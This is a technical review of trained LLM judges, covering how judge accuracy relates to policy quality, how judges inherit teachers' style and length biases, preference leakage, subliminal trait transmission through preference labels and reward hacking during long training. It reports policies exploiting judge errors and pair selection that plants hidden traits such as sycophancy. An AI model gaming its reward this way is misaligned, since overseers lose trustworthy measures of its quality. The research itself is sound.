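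Judge training usually helped. The table shows the share of hard pairs on which the verdict changed, for six trained judges and the models they started from.

| Judge | Before judge training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic (8B) | 57.3% | 44.0% |
| M-Prometheus (3B) | 68.7% | 49.0% |
| M-Prometheus (7B) | 81.5% | 52.8% |
| Prometheus 2 (7B) | 76.5% | 59.2% |
| JudgeLRM (7B) | 81.5% | 64.3% |
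| JudgeLRM (3B) | 68.7% | 75.7% |

Only two of the trained judges are more consistent than a judge that chose at random, which would change its verdict half the time when the two responses were swapped. If a developer used Skywork-Critic on pairs like these and kept only those with the same verdict in both orders, they would discard 44% of the data. If Skywork-Critic's errors in the two orders were independent, it would be right 67% of the time in each order and 81% of the time on the remaining pairs.

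When a different student judged each order, the verdicts also conflicted, on 14.5% of the easy pairs and 33.2% of the hard ones. These figures include disagreement between individuals, so they are not directly comparable with the models' figures.

On the hard set, a judge's preferences also depend heavily on whether it is asked to rate responses or compare them. GPT-5-Chat's ratings and comparisons agreed on only 41.5% of pairs, the highest rate of any model. Identical ratings probably account for some of the mismatches. But two developers who use the same judge on the same responses could get quite different preference data if one asks for ratings and the other for comparisons.

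### What happened to the policies?

Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on data from several labellers, using prompts from UltraFeedback. The table shows how often the resulting policies beat GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.

| Source of the preference pairs | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PairRM, a small model that compares responses | 39.3% |
| ArmoRM, a reward model | 40.5% |
| SFR-Judge-70B's ratings | 42.5% |
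| Rewrites by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 43.6% |
| Rewrites by SFR-Judge-70B | 44.3% |

SFR-Judge's ratings produced a better policy than either alternative, by 2.0 and 3.2 points. However, the PairRM and ArmoRM results come from another research group's paper, so the training may have differed in more than the labels.

The two rewriting results can be compared more directly, because SFR-Judge-70B started from the same Llama model. Judge training adds only 0.7 points, or about six of the 805 instructions, while a single win rate has a standard error of nearly two points at this sample size. Most of the benefit of rewriting therefore seems to be available without training a judge. But if the untrained model worked from SFR-Judge's critiques, the 0.7 points would reflect only rewriting skill, not the value of better critiques.

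Neither comparison includes the policy before DPO, or a prompted Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the rater. The experiment therefore can't show how much the policy improved in total, or how much judge training improved the ratings.

Yu and colleagues did include the starting policy. They trained an internal model on pairs labelled by either GPT-4o or RISE-Judge-32B and tested it on AlignBench, a Chinese benchmark scored out of 10. The headings in their published table are in the wrong order. The average is the last column, since only that column is the mean of the other two. Reading the headings in reverse gives these results:

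| Labeller | Reasoning | Language | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 7.20 | 7.61 | 7.41 |
| GPT-4o | 7.40 | 7.95 | 7.68 |
| RISE-Judge-32B | 7.60 | 7.97 | 7.79 |

Both sets of labels improved the policy. Training on RISE-Judge's labels instead of GPT-4o's raised the average score by 0.11 points, with almost all of the gain in reasoning and practically no difference on language tasks. That fits RISE-Judge's training data, which included many mathematics problems, and its accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions, which was 98.8% compared with 86.6% for GPT-4o.

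Yu and colleagues give no error bars, so the 0.11-point difference may be chance. GPT-4o both wrote the evaluations that RISE-Judge learned from and scored the answers. Preference leakage, covered in the next section, is a reason to discount gains measured this way. It casts more doubt on the improvement over the starting policy than on the lead over the policy trained on GPT-4o's choices, since that policy learned from GPT-4o directly.

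### Does a more accurate judge produce a better policy?

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) provide the most direct test in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained many judges for creative writing, used each one to train a policy, and compared the policies.

The teacher, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, was fine-tuned on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to predict which story had received more votes. It was right on 79% of held-out pairs. It then labelled almost 22,000 other pairs, which were used to train Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some of these models were trained with SFT to output only a letter, and others with GRPO to reason before choosing.

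The team then used each judge to train a policy through online DPO, in which the policy writes two new stories for each prompt, the judge picks one, the policy trains on that choice, and the cycle repeats. After training, the teacher compared the policies' stories, and the team converted the results into Elo ratings. A 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%.

At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the teacher more often than the letter-only judges did. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the letter-only judge reached the higher peak rating. Across all eight settings, its lead averaged 126 points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of about 67%. In five of the eight, the lead was too large to be explained by which comparisons were sampled.

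The same thing happened between two checkpoints of a single judge. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the teacher on 79.2% of pairs after 250 training steps and on 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step checkpoint produced the better policy.

Training the judge still helped the policy. A policy trained with a fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter letter-only judge peaked at 961 points, compared with 476 for one trained with the same judge before fine-tuning. Larger judges also helped, even when bigger than the policy. In a separate set of ratings, the five best checkpoints of a 4-billion-parameter policy averaged 1,467 points with a letter-only judge of the same size, 1,513 with an 8-billion-parameter judge and 1,630 with a 14-billion-parameter one.

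Raychev and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison between the two kinds of judge. The teacher that rated the policies also outputs only a letter, so it may share preferences unrelated to good writing with the letter-only judges. When another Qwen model compared 80 pairs of stories, it chose the story from the letter-only judge's policy 42 times, which shows no clear preference. High ratings also coincided with formulaic writing. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the letter-only judge's best policy began with the same line. Because the judges differ in both training method and output format, the experiment doesn't show that reasoning is harmful.

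Other studies also find that benchmark averages can mislead. Hong and colleagues' reinforcement-learning judge and the one distilled on all tokens had almost the same benchmark average. But in the best-of-eight creative test, responses picked by the distilled judge had a success rate of 61.2%, against 55.6% for the other. The distilled judge also had higher chat scores, so a developer who looked only at those would have chosen the better judge for this test. The judges in Lai and colleagues' experiments differed little in label accuracy but produced very different policies.

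Benchmark scores are more informative when the judge only picks the best of several responses, known as best-of-N sampling, than when a policy is trained on its choices. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports that reward models with higher scores on its benchmark also picked better answers to coding and mathematics problems. Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores correlate strongly with best-of-N results, but they describe the benchmark only as a helpful signal for reinforcement learning. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the difference between a judge's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy the "proxy gap".

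Best-of-N is easier to predict than online training because the judge scores only responses that the policy already writes, whereas each online update changes the responses the judge scores next. Ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset lies in between, since the judge labels the starting policy's responses once. Raychev and colleagues' results may therefore overstate the problem for developers who build one dataset and train on it once. A later section covers longer training against a judge, including the gpt-oss-120b study.

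A large gain in judging can bring only a small gain in the policy. Skill-RM raised the correlation on IF-RewardBench from 0.41 to 0.52. Chen, Jiang and colleagues then used it to train a policy to follow instructions, which averaged 45.9 on three benchmarks. A comparable policy trained with an earlier evaluator, VerIF, averaged 44.7.

### Why accuracy and policy quality can differ

Accuracy counts errors but ignores what they have in common. The DPO loss shows why that matters. Let $s$ be 1 if the judge prefers response $a$ to response $b$, and −1 if it prefers $b$. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, and the gradient for one pair is

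$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = -\frac{\beta}{2}\, s\, \big(\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(b \mid x)\big)$$

Suppose the judge errs at random with probability $\varepsilon$. Then the average of $s$ is $1 - 2\varepsilon$ times the correct value, so the average gradient is smaller but points in the same direction. A judge with 80% accuracy gives 60% of the full gradient, and one with 85% gives 70%. At first, the less accurate judge only slows the policy's improvement.

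Systematic errors change the direction of training. If the judge is wrong mainly when the worse response is longer, its errors train the policy to write longer responses. A judge with this bias and 85% accuracy could produce a worse policy than a judge with 80% accuracy whose errors are random. The calculation no longer holds exactly later in training, because the policy can start to memorise individual wrong labels.

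A judge may also make most of its errors on the kind of pair that the preference data contain. Here are two imaginary judges:

| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on easy pairs | 95% | 85% |
| Accuracy on close pairs | 45% | 60% |
| Benchmark with 80% easy pairs | 85% | 80% |
| Preference data with 20% easy pairs | 55% | 65% |

Judge X scores higher on the benchmark but is hardly better than chance on the preference data. The number of close pairs in the data depends on how the responses are paired. Pairing the highest-scoring of 16 responses with the lowest gives mostly easy pairs, in which case judge X could be the better choice.

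The size of the differences between scores matters too, at least in reinforcement learning. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied reward models. Accuracy depends only on the order of a reward model's scores. They proved that training also depends on the variance of the scores across the responses a policy is likely to write:

$$\text{Var}[r] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

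Here $y$ and $y'$ are two responses sampled independently from the policy. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $\text{Var}[r]^{-1/3}$, averaged over the training queries. Suppose a policy gives two equally likely responses to every query. One reward model scores them 0.9 and −0.9, a variance of 0.81, and another scores them 0.01 and −0.01, a variance of 0.0001. Both models rank the responses correctly, but the minimum training time is about 20 times as long with the second.

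A policy can therefore improve more slowly with a perfectly accurate reward model than with a less accurate one. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, Razin and colleagues found that training on an imperfect reward model sometimes worked better than training on the true reward. Multiplying every score by a constant doesn't necessarily solve the problem. A reward model may give widely different scores to strong and weak models' responses but nearly the same score to everything one policy writes, so the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another.

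This result doesn't carry over directly to DPO, which uses only the order of the two responses. A judge that barely separates a policy's responses causes problems earlier, when the developer builds the dataset. It either gives many responses equal scores, so the developer has to drop those queries, or chooses between them almost at random, which mislabels many pairs.

The policy's responses may also be unlike anything in the benchmark. RewardBench 2 contains responses from 20 models and from people, whereas a judge used to build preference data may label only one policy's responses. Malik and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can go much worse when the reward model and the policy come from different model lineages, even if the reward model scores well on the benchmark. Raychev and colleagues used Qwen3 models throughout, so such a mismatch can't explain why their more accurate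 judges produced worse policies.

A more relevant test compares the judge's choices with people's labels on pairs of the policy's own responses, chosen in the same way as the preference data. With 200 pairs, a measured accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way. That is precise enough to detect a judge that does badly on this policy's responses, but not to choose between two good judges. Choosing between them requires a short training run with each, after which people compare the resulting policies.

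## Which biases does the judge take over from its teacher?

A trained judge can take over its teacher's preference for the teacher's own style, and often a preference for long responses. Critiques can pass on the stylistic preference even when the labels look sound. Labels can also pass on traits with no visible connection to the text, but the clearest demonstrations come from experiments designed to produce this effect.

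### How a teacher's taste enters the data

A model that picks its own response isn't necessarily biased, because that response may be better. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) therefore calls a model's choice of its own summary illegitimate only when independent judges prefer the other summary. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) reports that two reasoning models also favoured their own responses, giving them higher win rates than the reference judgements did.

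The preference extends to related models. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), four families of open models compared one another's responses, with no model judging its own. The Qwen judge gave Qwen responses 62.0% of the available points, while the other judges gave them 54.4%. The Yi judge gave Yi responses only 49.7%, close to half, but the other judges gave them 42.1%. In all four families, the judge scored its own family's responses higher than the other judges did, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

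Familiarity may explain much of the family effect. On average, the judge assigned tokens in same-family responses about twice the probability it assigned tokens in other responses. When Awuni and colleagues allowed for this difference, the estimated family effect shrank by 61%. This is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that judges favour text because it is more predictable to them.

When such a model becomes a teacher, its taste affects both the label and the critique in each training sample. A teacher that tends to write three friendly paragraphs, like response B about the egg, may label B as better and praise B's warmth and detail in its critique. SFT trains the judge to reproduce both. Even if the label is right, the critique can teach the judge to look for the wrong things.

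*Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Auto-J's training data. GPT-4 compares two fact-checks and prefers one for its richness, depth and citations, although that response only mentions climate change and cites no source. A judge trained on GPT-4's evaluations makes a similar mistake. When it compares two answers to a request for persuasive essay topics, it prefers a long answer about classroom debates to one that names two topics, and praises the long answer's vividness and depth of knowledge.

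### The same inputs with two different teachers

The judge picks its teacher's responses much more often than their quality justifies, which Liu and colleagues call teacher preference bias. To measure it, they had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo evaluate the same pairs of responses, some of which GPT-4 had written. They then trained a separate copy of Mistral-7B-Instruct on each teacher's evaluations.

The main test was a selection from OffsetBias, a set of pairs meant to expose biased judges. GPT-4 wrote the worse response in every pair, prompted to drift off topic, leave things out or include factual errors. Other models wrote the better responses, so a judge that favours GPT-4's style scores badly.

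The table gives accuracy first with GPT-4 as the teacher, then with GPT-3.5. The "same label" rows use only the inputs on which the two teachers chose the same response. The Preference Collection is a dataset used to train Prometheus 2.

| Training pairs | OffsetBias | MT-Bench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-J, all | 18.2% / 26.9% | 70.0% / 69.5% | 58.3% / 56.5% |
| Auto-J, same label | 18.0% / 23.0% | 72.8% / 71.2% | 59.0% / 56.3% |
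| Preference Collection, all | 25.3% / 31.4% | 73.4% / 68.1% | 58.5% / 53.8% |
| Preference Collection, same label | 24.7% / 32.0% | 72.5% / 69.6% | 56.2% / 53.3% |

GPT-4 was the better teacher on the ordinary benchmarks but the worse one on OffsetBias, so a developer who looked only at the last two columns would have chosen it without noticing the worse OffsetBias result.

In the "same label" rows, the two judges trained on identical inputs and labels, so only the critiques can explain the difference between them. The evidence that labels also contribute is weaker. Liu and colleagues infer this from the Auto-J rows, where the gap between the judges narrows from 8.7 points to 5.0 once the labels match. But the gap narrows because GPT-3.5's judge gets worse, not because GPT-4's judge improves, and with the Preference Collection it widens from 6.1 points to 7.3.

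The teacher causes only part of the failure. Mistral scored 32.2% on OffsetBias before any judge training, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The bad responses are fluent and detailed, so a judge that favors fluent, detailed text will choose them regardless of who wrote them. Training on GPT-4's evaluations of Auto-J's pairs lowered the score by a further 14 points, and training on GPT-3.5's lowered it by 5.

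### Correcting the data with a second model

The proposed remedy, AGDe-Judge, adds an assistant, a cheaper model that doesn't share the teacher's preference for its own responses. It has three stages:

1. The assistant labels the same pairs as the teacher. A small model trains with DPO on 1,000 pairs where the two agree. For every pair, a program then computes the margin $h(y_w) - h(y_l)$, where $h$ is the log-ratio from the DPO loss, and discards the pair if the margin is below 5.
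2. The assistant lists the serious flaws in each response without saying which is better. It then rewrites the teacher's critique to take account of them.
3. The judge trains on the remaining labels and the rewritten critiques.

In the egg example, the second stage should shift the critique's main focus from the friendly tone to "twelve minutes gives a hard yolk". The next table shows the method's results with Auto-J's pairs. The last column averages six ordinary benchmarks.

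| Source of the evaluations | OffsetBias | Ordinary benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 18.2% | 74.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 26.9% | 74.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, mixed | 19.4% | 73.7% |
| GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-7B, mixed | 33.5% | 74.7% |
| AGDe-Judge with GPT-3.5 as assistant | 39.1% | 77.1% |
| AGDe-Judge with Qwen2.5-7B as assistant | 37.3% | 77.1% |

AGDe-Judge more than doubled the accuracy of GPT-4's judge on OffsetBias, and the ordinary scores also rose. OffsetBias accuracy was 27.4% when only the labels were filtered and 33.5% when only the critiques were rewritten, which again suggests that the critiques matter more for this bias.

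However, training on Qwen2.5-7B's evaluations of the same pairs, without any of GPT-4's, already reached 36.0%. With Qwen as the assistant, the whole procedure added only 1.3 points to that, plus about two points on the ordinary benchmarks. The score is also sensitive to the first-stage threshold. It was 27.7% with a threshold of 0 and 23.9% with a threshold of 10. The team compared these settings on the same benchmarks it reports, so the gain may be smaller on new data. A judge that scores 39.1% still picks GPT-4's deliberately bad response about 60% of the time.

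### When the final evaluator is related to the training data

Developers usually use a strong model to check whether the policy has improved. If that model is related to the one used to create the training data, the policy may score well simply because it has picked up a style the evaluator rates highly. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measures how much this inflates results.

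In their main experiment, three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B) each wrote responses to 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The team fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each set of responses, starting from versions without instruction training so that neither already had another model's style. The same three models then compared the resulting policies, so the experiment did not involve a trained judge.

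Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that evaluator $j$ gives to the policy trained on model $i$'s responses, against the policy trained on the other model's. The leakage score for two models $i$ and $j$ is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii} - A_i}{A_i} + \frac{W_{jj} - A_j}{A_j}\right), \qquad A_i = \frac{W_{ii} + W_{ij}}{2}, \quad A_j = \frac{W_{jj} + W_{ji}}{2}$$

On AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral policy a win rate of 55.1% against Gemini's, whereas Gemini gave that policy only 36.8%. GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above the average of the two, 45.95%. Gemini gave its own policy 63.2% and GPT-4o gave it 44.9%, so Gemini's figure is 16.9% above their average. The score is the mean of these two percentages, 18.4%. When the policies are about equally good, the score is nearly the same as the change in win rate from switching evaluators, here 18.3 points.

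These are the averages over AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions:

| Pair of models | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

A score near zero means that the two evaluators agree about the two policies. They may both be fair, but they would also agree if GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 shared the same bias. A high score doesn't show which evaluator is biased, so Li and colleagues had three people compare responses to 100 questions. Gemini favoured its own policies most, and Llama favoured its own least.

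The team distinguishes three kinds of relatedness and tested them on Mistral policies with GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Relation between the data's author and the evaluator | Score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance: the author was itself trained on the evaluator's responses | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, close versions | 8.9% |
| Same family, more distant versions | 2.8% |

The inheritance result matters most for trained judges. A style can pass from GPT-4o to one model and from that model to another, and GPT-4o will still favour the second model's output. A judge trained on GPT-4o's critiques inherits from it in a similar way, although the judge passes on choices rather than text.

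That difference probably helps. In another experiment, the policy wrote two responses to each prompt, GPT-4o or Gemini chose between them, and the policy trained on the choices with DPO. The leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for SFT. Li and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that DPO leads to less memorisation. A simpler explanation is that the policy never trains on the other model's writing.

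On AlpacaEval 2 alone, the DPO score was 2.7%, or roughly 2.7 points of win rate. That is too small to explain a large improvement but large enough to decide a comparison as close as the one between SFR-Judge and other labellers. SFR-Judge's teacher and final evaluator came from different model families, although GPT-4 had supplied some of the reference labels. RISE-Judge's gain is more vulnerable to bias because GPT-4o was both its teacher and its final evaluator.

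Evaluators do not seem to favour these policies because they recognise them. When asked to identify their own policies' responses, the three models did about as well as guessing. The responses do differ detectably, since a small classifier trained to tell which of three policies had written a response was right 82.4% of the time. Rewriting the responses in a neutral style cut the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and neutralising their formatting cut it to 9.8%. Leakage was also weakest on mathematics questions, where style has less influence on which answer is better.

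### Length

Many judges also favour long responses. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found this in three of the four judge models it examined, all except one from Skywork. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a judge trained on one teacher's evaluations inherits that teacher's length and position biases.

Choosing the longer response is often correct, so counting how often a judge does it isn't enough. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compares that figure with how often people choose the longer response. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses a measure that needs only reference labels:

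$$\text{length bias} = \text{accuracy when the longer response is better} - \text{accuracy when the shorter one is}$$

Developers usually counter length bias by balancing the judge's training data so that the longer response wins half the time. How well this works depends on who supplied the labels. Suppose the longer response is truly better in 500 of 1,000 pairs, and the teacher labels 95% of those correctly but only 75% of the rest. The teacher then picks the longer response in 475 + 125 = 600 pairs, and the developer drops 200 of these at random to balance the data.

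| | All 1,000 pairs | The 800 balanced pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Labels correct when the longer response is better | 95% | 93% |
| Labels correct when the shorter response is better | 75% | 82% |
| Length bias of the labels | 20 points | 11 points |

After balancing, length no longer predicts the label, but most of the wrong labels still favour the longer response. A judge that reproduced these labels perfectly would therefore still have about half the bias. When the reference labels are reliable, as in much of RISE-Judge's data, balancing removes length as a shortcut without leaving errors that mostly favour longer responses.

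Other methods change the training objective. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) combines balanced sampling with a length penalty in the reward model's loss. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* proposes training on ties. Two equally good responses of different lengths correspond to $q = 0.5$ in the confidence-weighted DPO loss. This loss is lowest when the model favours neither response, so training on such pairs teaches the model not to prefer a response for its length alone.

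Suppressing one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with reinforcement learning against a Skywork reward model, subtracting a penalty for every token. The responses became shorter, as intended, but the policy also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed, so the penalty caused these changes.

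Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a developer cannot tell from any score on a fixed set of responses whether a bias has disappeared or moved to another feature. The developer has to examine what the trained policy writes, and check other features as well as the one being corrected. They reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias, and none reported enough evidence to rule out such a shift.

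### Can labels pass on a trait unrelated to the text?

Style and length are visible in the responses, but a model can also pick up traits that don't show in its training data. Research on "subliminal learning" has found that a model fine-tuned on another model's number sequences can acquire that model's favourite animal, although the sequences never mention animals. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) asked in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* whether labels alone can have this effect when the policy writes the numbers itself.

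In their experiment, a Qwen2.5-7B policy wrote five continuations of each number sequence. The judge, a copy of the same model, calculated how much more likely each continuation became when the judge's system prompt said, for example, that it loved lions. The continuation with the largest increase became the preferred output in a DPO pair, and the one with the smallest increase became the rejected output. A second policy trained on the same pairs with the labels swapped.

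The team then asked both policies multiple-choice questions about their favourite animal. The first gave "lion" a higher probability than the second did on 96% of the questions. The figure was 82% for cats but 52% for pandas, which is about chance.

Unlike an ordinary judge, that judge selects exactly the pairs on which the trait makes the most difference. When the team asked the judge which of two sequences it preferred and averaged its answers over both orders, the figures were 12% for lions, 0% for cats and 34% for pandas. All three are below chance, so the labels pushed the policy away from the judge's favourite animal. A judge with a more deeply trained preference gave 84%, 2% and 62%. These results, which Magistrali and colleagues describe as preliminary, offer little sign that an ordinary judge's choices reliably transmit the trait.

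*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested a more common training method, GRPO. Small Llama and Qwen policies wrote lists of numbers or invented words, and a judge that favoured one animal scored each list by the probability it assigned to the text. Kim and Choi compared every policy with one whose judge favoured a different animal. The preference passed to the policy in 17 of the 48 combinations they designed.

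The effect arose because mentioning an animal in the judge's prompt made the judge favour slightly larger or smaller numbers, or words that shared letters with the animal's name. In the two combinations where Kim and Choi replaced the scores with ranks, the effect did not detectably change. The order of the responses was therefore enough to produce it, and a preference pair records that order.

The effects were very small, typically making the judge's animal about 7% more likely relative to the other. No effect was detectable in any combination with a judge from a different model family, or in any of the 16 with a larger judge. When the judge's prompt favored rude or harsh answers instead, some Qwen policies described themselves as slightly ruder or harsher. Their implied choices shifted by at most one percentage point, and in some conditions the underlying preference moved the opposite way.

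A judge can also influence a policy through which pairs it keeps. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, left the labels of existing preference datasets unchanged and selected pairs with the score

$$w = \log\frac{P(y_w \mid s, x)}{P(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{P(y_l \mid s, x)}{P(y_l \mid x)}$$

Here $s$ is a system prompt describing a trait, such as always replying in Spanish. The score is high when the prompt makes the better response more likely relative to the worse one. Each pair correlates only very weakly with the trait, but the effect adds up over thousands of pairs. Policies trained on the selected pairs replied in Spanish, although the dataset contained no Spanish. The method worked across model families.

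*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used the same technique to select 25,000 of 740,000 ordinary preference pairs. Training on these pairs made policies more sycophantic or misaligned than training on a random subset did. The paper also describes a partial defence, which is to search for prompts that describe the trait hidden in a dataset.

These selections deliberately optimised for a hidden trait, which an ordinary judge doesn't do. The evidence so far suggests that accidental transmission is weak and erratic, and that it occurs mostly between copies of the same small model. A developer has more reason to worry about biases that show in the text, such as a preference for flattery, because the judge rewards those directly. The selection results matter more if someone has tampered with the judge, or if it picks a small share of a very large pool.

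### Weighing the remedies

Using several teachers helps only if their biases differ. Adding GPT-3.5's evaluations to GPT-4's barely changed the OffsetBias score, while adding Qwen's raised it by 15 points. Awuni and colleagues found that changing which model families were on a panel of judges altered 18.5% of outcomes, compared with a panel that represented all four families equally. In a balanced panel, each family has one judge that favors it, so these preferences largely cancel out, but a preference for length remains if all the teachers share it.

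Human reference labels can correct errors that all the teachers share. But they filter only the labels, and the same-label experiment shows that critiques can pass on the bias by themselves. The most useful samples are probably those in which people rejected a response in the teacher's style and the teacher agreed, because the critique then has to explain what is wrong with such a response. Keeping the teacher's own responses out of the pairs it evaluates would be even simpler, though Liu and colleagues did not test this.

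Using an unrelated model for the final evaluation makes the measured gain more credible, though it doesn't improve the judge itself. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) does this for search, using one model to supply the training labels and another to score the results. The second model gave a small ranking system 0.771 on a scale from 0 to 1, but gave the larger system it had learned from only 0.577. The paper suggests that the larger system had fitted the first model's quirks.

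If a related evaluator is the only option, telling it to be impartial is not enough. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 wrongly favoured responses from models trained on its outputs more often than it wrongly rejected them. The difference was 17.8 points with an ordinary prompt and 18.3 with a warning about bias. Estimating the bias on similar held-out comparisons and subtracting it reduced the difference to 7.3.

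An evaluator from another company may still share the teacher's preferences, as may be the case with GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, so human raters should also compare some of the policies' responses. With 200 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ±7 points. That would be enough to detect inflation as large as Li and colleagues found with SFT. Narrowing the margin to three points, close to the effect they found with DPO, takes about 1,000 comparisons.

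## What happens when a model is trained against the judge for a long time?

A policy that trains against one judge for long enough often learns to exploit the judge's errors. This is called reward hacking: the judge's scores keep rising while the policy's responses stop improving or get worse. Using a stronger judge or updating the judge during training reduces the problem, but no remedy tested so far has eliminated it. In the best-documented case, a policy trained against small judges that had learned a strong teacher model's reasoning produced responses that the teacher overrated too.

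### Labelling once or labelling repeatedly

If a judge labels a fixed preference dataset, the policy can learn only the judge's errors on responses that the starting policy already writes. When the judge instead labels the policy's new responses after each round of training, anything it overrates becomes more common, so the judge rewards it more often in the next round.

Suppose the odds that a response has a feature the judge overrates start at 1 to 1,000, and each training step raises them by 5%. About 1% of responses have the feature after 50 steps, 12% after 100, half after 142, and 95% after 200. A fixed dataset of 4,000 responses from the starting policy would contain about four with the feature.

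Developers accept this risk because repeated labelling works much better on benchmarks. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on chat prompts, using the same reward model throughout and varying how often the policy wrote new responses. They ran a parallel experiment on mathematics, where a program checked the answers instead of a judge.

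| Training | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo evaluating | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o evaluating | Mathematics (Math500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3% | 21.3% | 47.4% |
| DPO, responses written once | 53.2% | 38.3% | 53.7% |
| DPO, new responses every 10 steps | 81.6% | 59.4% | 57.2% |
| DPO, new responses every step | 83.1% | 60.1% | 58.7% |
| GRPO | 75.2% | 55.0% | 58.1% |

The mathematics scores confirm that fresh responses can lead to real improvement. The chat scores are harder to interpret, because the policy may have learned a style that both the reward model and the GPT-4 evaluators rate highly.

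### An experiment with one teacher and many judges

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, followed policies through long training against trained judges. The team, from Meta and Yale, wanted to know whether judges that reason before scoring produce better policies than judges that output only a score. One open model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the teacher for the judges and as the final evaluator of the policies. The experiment had three steps:

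1. The teacher reasoned at length about each of about 164,000 responses from a pool of models, then gave it a whole-number score from 0 to 9. The protocol put following the user's instruction first. It also told the evaluator to treat any response crafted to win a high score as very poor.
2. The team trained Qwen3 models as judges. The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned by SFT to output the score alone. The reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 8 billion, learned by SFT to reproduce the teacher's reasoning as well as its score, and then trained with GRPO.
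3. Three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, all already trained to follow instructions) trained with GRPO against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. They used about 117,000 prompts that the judges had not seen. The teacher then scored their responses to 1,000 further prompts.

During GRPO, a reasoning judge that gave the score $\hat{s}$ when the teacher had given $s$ earned the reward

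$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

An error of one point lowered the reward by about 0.01, and an error of three points lowered it by 0.11. An output without a valid score received a reward of −1. GRPO mainly fixed formatting. After SFT alone, 5% to 10% of the judges' outputs were malformed, for example because they repeated themselves without stopping, and GRPO cut that to under 1%.

A policy's reward was the judge's expected score. A full run took about 120 hours and used 32 GPUs for the policy and another 32 for a reasoning judge.

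### High agreement, very different policies

The team measured each judge's agreement with the teacher on 738 held-out examples, using Krippendorff's alpha. On the scale here, 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Judge | Agreement with the teacher | Policies, by the teacher's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Score only, 14B | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| Score only, 14B, with rubrics from the teacher | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
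| Reasoning, trained with GRPO alone, 4B | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| Reasoning learned from the teacher, then GRPO, 4B | 85.9 | High scores |
| Reasoning learned from the teacher, then GRPO, 8B | 89.3 | High scores |

The agreement scores did not predict the outcome of training. Training against the judge with the highest agreement in the table led to reward hacking, while training against a judge almost four points lower produced a model that the teacher scored highly. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) likewise found in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that a judge's accuracy on a fixed test did not predict whether a policy would exploit it, but an audit of both the judge and the starting policy before training did.

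Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up reward hacking. Most of them eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while the scores the teacher gave them fell. With a larger judge, the teacher's scores generally peaked higher and fell later, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent the fall. The team also tried four strengths of a penalty for drifting from the starting policy with that judge, and none of them prevented it.

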